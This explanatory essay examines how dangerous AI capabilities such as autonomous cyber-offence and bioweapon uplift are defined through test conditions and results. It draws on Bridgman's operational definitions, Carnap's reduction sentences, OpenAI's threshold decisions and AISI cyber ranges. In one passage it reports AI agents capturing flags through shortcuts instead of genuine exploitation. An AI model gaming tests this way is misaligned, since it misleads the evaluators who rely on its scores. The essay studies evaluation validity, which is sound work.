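# Defining dangerous AI capabilities by test conditions and results, and the systems such definitions leave unclassified

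## What a capability definition must settle and what an evaluation protocol contains

In the governance of artificial intelligence, a dangerous capability is an ability of an AI system that could contribute to severe harm, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Nobody can identify such an ability by reading a model's code, because skills emerge in training without anyone building them in. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, observe that companies learn what a system can do only by testing it, and that testing sometimes fails to show this. Developers, government institutes and regulators therefore count a system as having a capability when it produces certain results under certain test conditions. In the 1920s and 1930s, the physicist Percy Bridgman and the philosopher Rudolf Carnap worked on the general problem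 of how far tests can define properties, such as length and solubility.

OpenAI had to decide whether GPT-6 Astra, the model it released in September 2026, was capable of autonomous cyber-offence, that is, of attacking computer systems without a person guiding each step. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule this out. By 1 September the company's answer was yes, and *Path to Astra* (2026) placed the model at the level OpenAI calls Critical, the first model it had placed there. The answer mattered for Astra's development and release. OpenAI had already delayed parts of both while it strengthened its protections, and it decided to open the most advanced cyber functions only to a small group of testers at first.

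### Why the answer has to be yes or no

OpenAI made this decision under a safety framework, which is a company's policy for handling severe risks from its models. Such frameworks typically contain capability thresholds, which are levels of capability, described in words, at which stated safeguards are required. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They looked for a rule that if a measure of risk reaches its threshold, a matching measure of protection must reach its own threshold.

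Capability comes in degrees, but the "if" condition of such a rule is either met or not. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model at the High level needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough. Each stage of a model's life also requires a definite answer. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to outside users.

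Legislators have also begun to rely on the frameworks. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give the AI Office a framework. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish theirs and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation. A regulator who wants to show that a company released a model without the safeguards it had promised must first establish that the model had crossed the threshold.

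### From the words of a threshold to something observable

Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for instance by "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" (systems whose owners have strengthened them against attack). In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August 2026 that a new version of the framework was coming, but in September OpenAI still judged Astra by conditions for Critical that almost exactly matched the 2025 wording.

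Before a laboratory can test for "automating end-to-end cyber operations", somebody has to decide what counts as one operation, how well defended a reasonably hardened target is, and how often the model has to succeed. The laboratory itself observes only test results, such as those reported in Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). On a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program or machine to retrieve a hidden string of text, GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November. Deciding whether 76% amounts to High requires judgment, and OpenAI planned at the time as though each new model could reach that level.

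The evidence on Astra comes much closer to the definition of Critical, but applying the definition still requires judgement. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attack code for known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in its training data, OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed vulnerabilities in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. While working on these, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led sessions, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying machine, and on a hardened operating system it went from an ordinary user account to full control. The first of the two alternative conditions for Critical requires working exploits "in many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI's public account of the expert sessions covers one browser and one operating system.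 The company judged that the evidence taken together was enough, and it may well have been right, but that conclusion did not follow from the test scores alone.

OpenAI is not unusual here. Stelling and colleagues assessed whether twelve companies had defined how much risk they would accept, and all twelve scored below 25%. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without attaching measurable conditions to them. The AI developer Anthropic acknowledges in its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), that it cannot yet give much detail in advance on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

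### The tests, and the parts of a protocol

An evaluation protocol is a written procedure that specifies the system to be tested, the test conditions, the results to be recorded and the rule for interpreting them.

Most protocols draw on a few basic kinds of test. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that evaluators score in the same way for every model. Capture-the-flag exercises are often packaged as benchmarks. A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a model can attempt an attack from start to finish. An uplift study compares people who attempt a task with the model's help with people who attempt it without that help, and the difference in their results is the uplift. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an account of current practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, automated benchmarks are quick to run but often give limited insight, while uplift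 studies take longer and give better evidence about real-world risk.

All of these are stand-ins, since no evaluator can test a model on a working power grid. Barnett and Thiergart call them proxy tasks and say that failure on one is reassuring only if success at it is necessary for success at the dangerous task. They think evaluators might be able to defend that assumption for human attackers, whose methods experts can study. They see no way yet to justify it for a model acting on its own, because the model might use a method that no human would.

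Whatever the kind of test, a protocol has to settle these things:

- The system under test. What attacks a network is a model together with its scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts, and with whatever safeguards are active. OpenAI aims to test with the best scaffolds available and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. The choice can slip even in the wording of a threshold. In 2025 the company wrote the first Critical condition for a "tool-augmented model"; restating it for Astra, it wrote only "the model".
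- The tasks, for example the 20 browser-engine vulnerabilities above.
- The tools. In one protein-design test Astra could run Python code and search the web, and it had 5,000 labelled sequences to learn from.
- The time and compute budget: how long the system may run and how much computation it may use. A model that fails in an hour might succeed in a week.
- Elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, training and compute that evaluators use to bring out a system's best performance. Anthropic (2026), in its public log of changes to its policy, acknowledges that some of its evaluations before October 2024 lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step.
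- The number of attempts. One success in ten tries is a poor exam result, but it may be all that an intruder needs.
- The scoring rule, which determines what counts as success on a task. On one virology test a model earns credit only if it picks out every true statement in a list and no false one.
- The decision rule, which leads from scores to a verdict. OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" for each automated test, a score fixed beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached the level. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, then weighs all the evidence. It can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for more research.

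The test conditions (T) are the system, tasks, tools, budget, elicitation and attempts. The result (R) is the outcome that counts as showing the capability under the protocol.

The biology tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, show how much one of these parts, the rule for scoring refusals, can affect a result. Astra refuses many questions about dangerous biology, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered correctly. OpenAI therefore reports each score twice, the second time counting refusals as successes, which gives a cautious upper estimate.

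| Test | Indicative threshold | Score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended (108 questions) | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting (60 questions) | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench (156 questions) | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

On the tacit-knowledge test, the same answers score well below the 80% threshold under one scoring rule and well above it under the other. The 31% threshold for virology is an estimate of how an expert at the 80th percentile would score, based on a sample of 36 virologists. OpenAI counted three of the four tests as above threshold, noted that two of those three may have become too easy to be informative, and decided to treat Astra as High in biology as a precaution.

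### What different thresholds would require one to observe

The cyber thresholds describe something a system does by itself, so an evaluator can, at least in principle, observe it directly. The evaluator gives the system a goal and a hardened target, then checks whether it breaks in without human help. Astra's escape from the browser is close to this kind of observation. One clear success is strong evidence of the capability, provided the target resembles the ones that matter.

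In biology, the thresholds concern the help a model gives a person. OpenAI rates a model High if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices with only a basic technical background that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. Anthropic has a similar threshold for models that significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to obtain and deploy such weapons. It has a further threshold for models that could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a novel weapon. "Counterfactual" means that the capability is defined by the difference between what someone achieves with the model and what the same sort of person achieves without it. An evaluator who studies only the model's answers has to infer that difference.

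What a model adds also depends on who uses it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, pictures each actor on a ladder with some rungs already in place, so the model's contribution depends on which rungs are missing. The article cites two uplift studies with different results. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, a trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory, AI models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed the multistage work. An evaluation protocol that measures whether people can write a procedure may therefore find a capability where one that measures whether they can carry it out finds none. The baseline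 is also a problem, because OpenAI compares against the tools available in 2021, which a control group using today's internet does not quite reproduce.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the hardest to observe because it concerns an effect on the work of whole research organisations. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably relate to automation. It defines this acceleration as double the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities, so that one year brings as much progress as two years would at the baseline rate. If normal progress multiplies the effective scale of AI development by *g* in a year, the doubled rate multiplies it by *g*². In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency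 each grow threefold in a year, so *g* is 9 and the threshold is about 81.

This differs from doubling each researcher's productivity, because twice the input to research need not yield twice the progress. Anthropic reworded the threshold in April 2026 because the earlier text could be read as referring to productivity.

To apply the acceleration test, an evaluator must compare the current rate of AI progress with the rate there would have been without much help from AI, and with the fastest rate sustained over at least three earlier generations of models. The evaluator must also find it plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for much of the doubling. Testing a single model provides none of this evidence, which may also arrive late. For its Critical level in AI self-improvement, OpenAI lists a fivefold speed-up sustained for several months as a "lagging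 indicator", meaning that it appears only after the capability has been in use for some time. Anthropic can act on a doubling that it only expects, which lets it respond earlier but makes its verdict depend on a forecast.

An evaluation protocol classifies a system as having or lacking a capability when the tests ran as prescribed and the results fall clearly on one side. Other systems remain unclassified. Between 7 August and 1 September 2026, Astra was one of them, because OpenAI had tested it but could not say whether it had the capability. Another model may have been tested with too little elicitation, or with safeguards active that an attacker would remove, so its low scores do not establish whether it has the capability. And anyone who downloads an openly published model and trains it further has a system that no evaluator has examined. People still have to decide whether to release,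 restrict or stop work on these unclassified systems.

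## Operational definition: identifying a capability with the procedure that measures it

The most direct way to make a threshold observable is to let the test define the capability. "Capable of autonomous cyber-offence" would then mean only "produces result R under test conditions T". This is an operational definition, which identifies a property with the procedure that measures it. Bridgman proposed such definitions for physics in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) quotes his boldest statement of the view: "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations".

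### Length, pressure and the rule for sharing a name

Bridgman's main example was length. A table can be measured with a ruler, while astronomers measure the distance to the Moon by timing a beam of light there and back. A beam sent to a distant star would take too long to return, so they work out the distance through a much longer chain of observation and calculation. Bridgman held that each set of operations gives a separate concept and, strictly, ought to have its own name, although people ordinarily call all the results lengths. He doubted that "length" still had a clear meaning at the scale of electrons.

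Bridgman relaxed this rule in one case. He let physicists keep a single name for two procedures if the results agree, within experimental error, wherever both can be carried out. He called this agreement a "practical justification" for the shared name, but did not think it proved that both procedures measured the same thing.

He worried about this because of his own laboratory work. At Harvard he produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had reached before, which won him the Nobel Prize in 1946. Every existing gauge failed at those pressures, so he couldn't say what pressure he had reached until he devised a new way to measure it. As he reached still higher pressures, he repeatedly needed new gauges.

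The other influence was Einstein's special theory of relativity, which Bridgman had to teach from 1914. Einstein had seen that "at the same time" has no fixed meaning for two distant events until someone specifies how to judge it, for instance by sending light from each event to the midpoint between them. Bridgman concluded that physicists had applied familiar terms under new conditions without checking that the old procedures still worked there. He also concluded that any detail of a procedure might matter. For example, he asked whether the way one jumped aboard a moving streetcar with a metre stick would affect the measurement.

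People who test AI systems for hacking skill now have a similar problem with their tests. According to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), companies were redesigning their cyber tests by July 2026, and the testing laboratory Irregular had released a new one in late June. Bridgman would have asked whether the new test measures the same thing as the old one.

### Cyber-offence under a strict operational definition

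The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, gives the conditions of its two kinds of cyber test in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* One is a set of 70 narrow tasks in skills such as reverse engineering and web exploitation. A model gets five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. The other is a cyber range, such as The Last Ones, in which the model attempts a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. It gets up to 100 million tokens per run, and AISI records how many steps it completes.

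On a strict reading of Bridgman, "solves this task set" and "completes this cyber range" are two different concepts, and "good at cyber-offence" has no meaning beyond them. Changing the test conditions also changes the concept. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that performance on two ranges rose steadily with the logarithm of the computation a model could use and did not plateau. So "completes the range with 10 million tokens" and "completes the range with 100 million tokens" would be different capabilities.

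There is a lot to be said for this. A developer, a regulator and a critic could argue for months about whether a model can automate "end-to-end cyber operations". If they accept a definition that names the range, the budget and the number of steps, all they can dispute is whether the run followed the procedure, and any of them with access to the model and the range can repeat it. (Bridgman himself cared little for this advantage. He thought of operations as private, something each scientist had to perform and check personally, and it was psychologists who took up his idea because operations were public.)

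The advantage depends on writing down the whole procedure, which test designers often fail to do. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks that test knowledge and analysis through questions, not through attacks carried out by the model. The audit covered nine settings per benchmark, such as the prompt wording and the rule for extracting an answer. The documentation alone was not enough to reproduce 44 of the 72 settings.

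Some of these settings look trivial but can change a score greatly. One benchmark cut off each response at the first line break. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so its responses were cut off before they reached an answer. Letting the model finish raised its score by 85.9 percentage points. Another benchmark left unreadable answers out of the total. Gemma-4 gave two readable answers to 1,000 questions, both correct, and scored 100%. Counting all 1,000 questions would have given it 0.2%.

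A drawback of the strict definition is that it gives no reason to infer anything beyond the test. AISI's ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so anyone worried about a defended network has to infer a model's performance there from its performance on the range. That inference normally assumes an ability that the model brings to both settings, and the strict operationalist does not recognise one. The definition is also no use for classifying a system that nobody has tested, which is the gap Carnap's partial definitions were meant to handle.

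### Objections and replies

The philosopher Donald Gillies pointed out in 1972 that if a measurement method defines a concept, there is no point in asking whether the method is valid, because it is valid by convention. Yet people do ask whether cyber tests are valid, and the answers are informative. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) examines records of how AI agents solved capture-the-flag exercises and separates genuine solves from shortcuts. The agents reached the exploitation stage, where an attacker makes use of a flaw, in 89% of the genuine solves and 42% of the shortcuts. On the Cybench benchmark, typically only 62% of solves were genuine. If the capability is defined as capturing the flag, the agents that took shortcuts had it as fully as those that solved the exercises genuinely.

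An operationalist can reply that reading the records is a second operation, which defines a second concept, "captures the flag by exploiting a flaw". This is consistent, but it doesn't explain why anyone should care more about the second concept than the first. Presumably people do because they had some idea of hacking before they designed either procedure. Bridgman conceded in 1938 that equating meanings with operations was "obviously going too far when taken out of context".

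The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a better reply, using the example of the 18th-century potter Josiah Wedgwood. He wanted to measure temperatures in his kilns at which mercury boils away and glass melts. He built a scale based on how much clay shrinks at great heat, assuming that it shrinks in proportion to temperature. Later he converted his scale into degrees Fahrenheit by using the expansion of silver, which overlapped with the mercury thermometer at lower temperatures and with the clay at higher ones. The conversion gave 21,877°F for his air furnace. The chemist John Frederic Daniell thought some of Wedgwood's results could not be right. Anyone who worked with silver crucibles knew that silver melts soon after it turns bright red, and the small amount of extra fuel this took could not account for a melting point as high as Wedgwood's. Daniell could question the method because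 "temperature" was already tied to fires, fuel and melting metal as well as to thermometers.

In 1966, Carl Hempel objected that operationalism would break science into a "theoretically endless" supply of concepts. Cyber-offence would quickly split in this way. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a survey of automated penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), distinguishes benchmarks for isolated skills, complete attacks on one machine, attacks that spread across several machines, particular known vulnerabilities and single stages of an attack. Every change of scaffold, token budget or scoring rule would multiply these again. A safety framework would need a separate threshold for each, and would have to start again after every revision of a test. Hempel thought scientists must be free to revise the operations they began with, because they are looking for a simple and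 unified account of the world.

Bridgman's rule about agreement answers part of this. Evaluators can use one name for two tests that agree where both apply, so the number of concepts depends on evidence and needn't be endless. But to show that the tests agree, they have to run both on the same systems. If laboratories retire a test because every new model passes it, and replace it with one that every older model fails, there may be no models on which the two can be compared. Evaluators will still use the same name for both tests, but the rule doesn't justify it in that case.

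Bridgman accused Einstein of abandoning operational thinking in the general theory of relativity. Einstein answered in 1949 that not every statement in a physical theory needs its own operational test. Bridgman already accepted some concepts without one, such as the stress inside a solid body, which nobody measures directly. His considered position was that a theory only has to connect to measurement somewhere. That is reasonable, but the physicist R. B. Lindsay observed that it meant Bridgman agreed with Einstein.

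AI evaluation has its own theoretical quantities. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that a benchmark score is never a direct measurement of capability and that evaluators who treat it as one are relying on an unstated theory. The simplest such theory comes from psychological testing:

φ = θ + ε

Here φ is the observed score, θ the true score, and ε a random error that averages out to zero. A strict operationalist would define the capability as φ. In item response theory, a more elaborate approach, ability determines the probability of solving each task:

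P(success) = σ(*a*θ − *b*)

Here *b* is the task's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the task separates stronger from weaker test-takers. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Two models that solve the same share of tasks can get different values of θ if they fail on different ones. No single operation measures θ directly, but an evaluator who has estimated it can predict how likely the model is to solve a task it hasn't attempted, provided the task's *a* and *b* are known, which is close to what a decision about release requires.

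Jo and Wilson also caution that these formulas assume errors are random, which is roughly true of people's errors. A language model's errors shift systematically with the phrasing of the question, the model's settings and the rest of its context, so repeating the same test in the same form will not average them out.

### Operational definitions as provisional indicators

Psychologists adopted operational definitions more eagerly than physicists, and some soon found a less extreme use for them. Edward Tolman, who studied problem-solving in rats, defined hunger by the time since an animal's last feeding. He did so because he needed something related to hunger that he could control, not because he thought hunger was a number of hours. B. F. Skinner, a leading behaviourist, wrote that Bridgman's equation of a concept with its operations "cannot be taken literally", in a passage reprinted in the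 B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 28*.

The philosopher Uljana Feest reads the psychologists' definitions as partial and temporary. On her account, researchers were stating which observations they would take as signs of a property, and they expected to revise the list as they learned more. On this reading, "completes The Last Ones" would be an indicator of cyber-offence capability. It could mislead, and researchers could replace it with a better indicator of the same capability.

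Gillies's question then makes sense again, and psychologists have a name for it. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property that its users say it measures. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl gave the classic account in 1955, and Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, applies it to language models. A property such as reasoning gets its meaning from a network of expected relations to other properties and to observable results. Researchers should write the network down before they build a test. They then check several things:

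- Whether independent tests of the same narrow task agree.
- Whether scores predict the practical outcome of interest.
- Whether scores rise and fall with those for related abilities (convergent analysis).
- Whether they are independent of scores for abilities that the theory treats as separate (discriminant analysis).

A failed check doesn't show whether the test or the network is at fault. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still immature.

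The psychometrician Denny Borsboom rejects this approach. He holds that a test is valid only if the property it is meant to measure exists and differences in that property cause the differences in scores, and that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Freiesleben replies that researchers can't yet locate complex abilities inside a language model. He adds that if such causes exist, they will produce correlations, so the absence of the expected ones counts against a test on either view. That seems right, but Borsboom's objection still applies to tests that do show the expected correlations, since two tests can agree for reasons unrelated to the capability they are named after.

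### Whether two cyber tests measure one capability

AI benchmarks often rank models similarly even when they test different things. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared model rankings on 15 benchmarks, using a correlation that equals 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Benchmarks in different categories agree because newer models tend to beat older ones at nearly everything. Epoch AI warns that this effect is largest for benchmarks that cover many years of models, such as one with results from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. A correlation of 0.7 between two cyber tests would therefore be weak evidence that they measure a shared ability specific to cyber-offence.

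Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked for both kinds of evidence, benchmarks that agree where theory predicts it and benchmarks that diverge where it doesn't. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight that had become too easy or had formatting problems, and grouped the rest by the concept each was supposed to measure. Knowledge benchmarks correlated with reasoning benchmarks about as well as the benchmarks within either group correlated with each other. Benchmarks for some safety concepts, including bias and the refusal of harmful requests, often agreed poorly with others with the same label.

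They also tested directly whether two benchmarks measure one ability or two. For each pair, they hid a fifth of the models' individual results and predicted them first with one ability score per model for both benchmarks, then with a separate score for each benchmark. If separate scores predict much better, the benchmarks probably measure different things. Splitting reasoning from knowledge improved a standard measure of predictive accuracy by 0.011, less than the 0.016 gained by splitting one reasoning benchmark from another. Splitting refusal from over-refusal (turning down harmless requests) improved it by 0.062, which shows the method can detect a difference when there is one.

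Desai and colleagues estimated how much a shared concept and a shared scoring format each contributed to the correlation between two benchmarks. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they distinguished only between benchmarks graded by another language model and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and concept contributed nothing. This is a problem for anyone building cyber tests, since two capture-the-flag sets might agree largely because they share a format. Agreement between tests built in different ways would be stronger evidence that they measure the same capability.

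Desai and colleagues used only tasks that a model completes in a single response, which rules out cyber ranges. The audit by Berriche and colleagues covered ten models and 23 cybersecurity tasks. A single dimension accounted for 95.25% of the variation in scores, so nearly all the tasks separated strong models from weak ones in the same way. But the ten models ranked quite differently on two benchmarks that both test how well models rate the severity of vulnerabilities. Agreement between the two rankings was 0.29 on a scale from −1 to 1, which means that, ignoring ties, about 29 of the 45 pairs of models were in the same order on both benchmarks and 16 were in opposite orders. Agreement was 0.24 between two tests of identifying the attacker.

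Berriche and colleagues trace these disagreements largely to scoring conventions, such as whether a test gives partial credit or accepts another name for the same hacking group. A strict operationalist has to say that the two tests measure different concepts of severity rating. On the moderate reading, the tests may measure the same skill with incompatible marking schemes, and an evaluator could find out by marking both the same way. The best practical argument for the moderate reading is probably that it allows for a disagreement being a mistake.

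AISI's comparison is suggestive for tests in which a model actually attacks something. GLM-5.2, an openly published model, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on the narrow tasks but got only as far as the older Claude Opus 4.5 on a range called The Last Ones. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks but fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model, on the range. The range's larger token budget doesn't obviously explain these differences, since AISI found the same matches on the narrow tasks when it allowed 50 million tokens per task. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. It also can't tell whether a model that stops partway lacks the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep following a long plan.

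To reduce that last uncertainty, evaluators could run a few dozen models of similar overall strength on the narrow tasks, on several ranges, and on long projects unrelated to security, such as building a large piece of software. They would then remove the part of each score that general ability predicts, a correction that Desai and colleagues recommend for future work. If what remains of the range scores correlates with the narrow cyber scores, that is some support for giving both the same name. If it correlates with the software project scores instead, the ranges mostly measure persistence. Evaluators could also give a model extra training in exploitation and check whether both cyber scores rise, as the readings on two different thermometers should when the object they measure is heated.

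Bridgman asked for the same numbers, so even a perfect match in rankings would not meet his standard. A success rate on 70 tasks and a count of completed steps have no common unit, so the order of the models doesn't show how many steps correspond to a given success rate. A company that sets a threshold on one test and later switches to another needs that conversion. Epoch AI makes such a conversion for general ability by fitting a curve to each benchmark that gives the expected score at every point on a common scale. The same could be done for cyber tests, using models that score between zero and full marks on both. Beyond the range those models cover, the curve is a guess and can be far off, as with Wedgwood's furnace at 21,877°F.

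## Reduction sentences: defining a capability only for systems that have been tested

Carnap met the problem of classifying untested things when he tried to define words such as "soluble" and "fragile", which describe how a thing reacts under certain conditions. He belonged to the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers who wanted scientific statements to be testable by observation. According to *Two Constants in Carnap's View on Scientific Theories* (Lutz, 2020), Carnap supposed in 1928 that scientists could define all their concepts explicitly in terms of experience. By 1936 he had concluded that they could not define words like "soluble" this way. In *Testability and Meaning* (Carnap, 1936), he proposed a partial definition for such words, which applies to things that someone has tested and leaves the rest unclassified.

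### Two definitions that classify every untested system

This example uses four imaginary AI systems and two tests. The first is a 32-step cyber range with a fixed scaffold and token budget, and a system passes by completing every step. The second is an exploit test built from 20 recently disclosed browser vulnerabilities, and a system passes by writing working attack code for at least ten.

- System A attempted the range and passed. It has not taken the exploit test.
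- System B attempted the range and failed. It has not taken the exploit test either.
- System C has taken neither test.
- System D passed the range and failed the exploit test.

Suppose at first that a laboratory uses only the range. Let T(x) mean that system x attempts the range under the stated conditions, R(x) that it passes, and Cap(x) that it is capable of autonomous cyber-offence. The obvious definition is that a system is capable if and only if it passes the range if it attempts it:

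Cap(x) ↔ (T(x) → R(x))

The double arrow stands for "if and only if" and the single arrow for "if ... then". In the logic Carnap was using, "if P then Q" is a material conditional, which is false only when P is true and Q is false. System A attempted the range and passed, so the right-hand side is true of A, and A is capable. System B attempted it and failed, so the right-hand side is false of B, and B is not capable. System C never attempted it, so "if C attempts the range, it passes" is true, and C is capable under the definition, as is anything else that never attempted the range, such as a pocket calculator.

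Carnap's own example was a wooden match that had never been in water and never could be, because he had burnt it completely the day before. He was confident that it had not been soluble. But there was no occasion on which the match was in water and failed to dissolve, so "whenever it is in water, it dissolves" is true of it, and the definition classifies it as soluble. Wilson, in *Dispositions Defined*, adds that if "insoluble" means "if it is in water, it does not dissolve", the match is also insoluble, because that conditional is true of a match that never got wet. By the same reasoning, system C would be both capable and incapable.

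An evaluator could instead define a capable system as one that has attempted the range and passed:

Cap(x) ↔ (T(x) and R(x))

A and B are classified as before, but C now counts as lacking the capability, as does every other untested system. This definition happens to classify the match correctly, but it would misclassify a lump of sugar that burnt up before anyone put it in water.

Carnap thought that neither definition matched what scientists want from a word like "soluble". They want to leave untested cases open until further research settles some one way and some the other, rather than count all of them as soluble or all as insoluble. Read as policies, the first definition presumes that untested systems are dangerous and the second that they are safe. Carnap did not consider defining solubility by what a thing *would* do in water, although, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's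 *The Reconstruction of Scientific Theories*, he mentioned a related possibility in later work.

### The reduction sentence

Carnap's solution was to move the test condition to the front:

T(x) → (Cap(x) ↔ R(x))

In words, a system that attempts the range is capable if and only if it passes. Carnap called this a bilateral reduction sentence because it covers both having the property and lacking it. For A, T and R are both true, so A is capable. For B, T is true and R is false, so B is not capable. For C, T is false, so the whole sentence is true whether or not C is capable, and neither verdict follows. The undetermined region is therefore exactly the set of systems that have not attempted the range.

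If nothing could ever meet the test condition, that region would contain everything. Carnap excluded reduction sentences with such conditions, for example that a thing be both heated and not heated, or that light travel at 400,000 km per second. He also required that people know how to bring about the test condition before he would call something a method of testing. If an elicitation protocol required evaluators to have used the best prompts and scaffold that anyone could ever devise, nobody would know how to meet that condition, so evaluators could not use the protocol to classify any system.

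A definition also lets one replace the defined word with its definition wherever it occurs, which Carnap accepted is generally impossible for words introduced by reduction sentences. For example, one might reasonably worry that some system nobody has tested is capable of autonomous cyber-offence, but the reduction sentence provides no way to rewrite this as a claim about attempts and passes. The two explicit definitions do allow a rewrite, but the results are absurd. The first makes the claim true whenever an untested system exists, and the second makes it false by definition.

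According to Carnap's sentence about solubility, if anyone puts x in water at any time t, x is soluble if and only if it dissolves at t. The sentence gives a time for the test but not for solubility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it therefore has a factual consequence, namely that a thing that dissolves once will dissolve every other time it is in water. Carnap's claim that a bilateral reduction sentence has no factual content is true only of the version that leaves out times.

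This consequence is harmless for sugar but often not for a language model, because a model's output is usually partly random and the same model can pass a test on Monday and fail it on Tuesday. Suppose a system succeeds on any single attempt with probability 0.3, and passes the test if it succeeds at least once in five independent attempts. It passes with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83. If evaluators run the whole five-attempt test twice, the two results differ with probability 2 × 0.83 × 0.17, or about 28%. When they differ, the dated sentence classifies the system as both capable and not capable. With 20 attempts per test, the probability of a disagreement falls below 0.2%.

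Carnap later allowed probabilistic rules, for example that a thing in a certain state has a 0.8 probability of producing a certain observable event. He thought such rules were especially important in psychology. Under such a rule, one failure after a success is evidence to weigh and does not create a contradiction.

### Separate tests for having and lacking a capability

A laboratory may trust a pass more than a failure. A system that completes the range has probably shown that it can do so, while one that fails may only have had a poor scaffold. Carnap had a more general form that suits this case, the reduction pair, which uses one test for having the property and another for lacking it:

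T(x) → (R(x) → Cap(x))

T′(x) → (R′(x) → not Cap(x))

Let T and R be the ordinary attempt at the range and a pass, as before. Let T′ be a more demanding trial, in which evaluators give the system extra training in attack techniques and ten times the token budget, and let R′ be the result that it still completes fewer than five steps. The first sentence makes a system capable if it attempted the range and passed. The second makes it not capable if it did very badly in the demanding trial. The undetermined region is everything else:

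not [(T(x) and R(x)) or (T′(x) and R′(x))]

The region this pair leaves undetermined can contain tested systems, unlike the region left by a bilateral sentence. B attempted the range and failed, but nobody has put it through the demanding trial, so B is undetermined under this pair. A system that has taken both tests is also undetermined if it has never passed the ordinary range and it completes 12 steps in the demanding trial.

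Without the second sentence of the pair, a protocol's results could show that a system has the capability, but never that a system lacks it. In these terms, Barnett and Thiergart's doubts about proxy tasks are doubts about whether anyone has a usable R′ for a model acting on its own.

### Adding a second test

Scientists often have several ways of detecting the same property. Carnap's example was the strength of an electric current. They can measure it by the heat it produces in a wire, by the movement of a magnetic needle, by the silver it separates from a solution or by the hydrogen it separates from water. Each method can have its own reduction sentence. The laboratory can do the same with its two tests, using 1 for the range and 2 for the exploit test:

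T₁(x) → (Cap(x) ↔ R₁(x))

T₂(x) → (Cap(x) ↔ R₂(x))

Now only systems that have taken neither test are undetermined. Suppose a fifth system has never attempted the range but passes the exploit test. It was undetermined before the laboratory added the second sentence, and now it is capable. If the laboratory had started from the definition "attempted the range and passed", it would already have declared the system not capable, and would now have to withdraw the definition and write another. Carnap's main argument for using reduction sentences while research continues is that a new sentence adds verdicts without changing the earlier ones.

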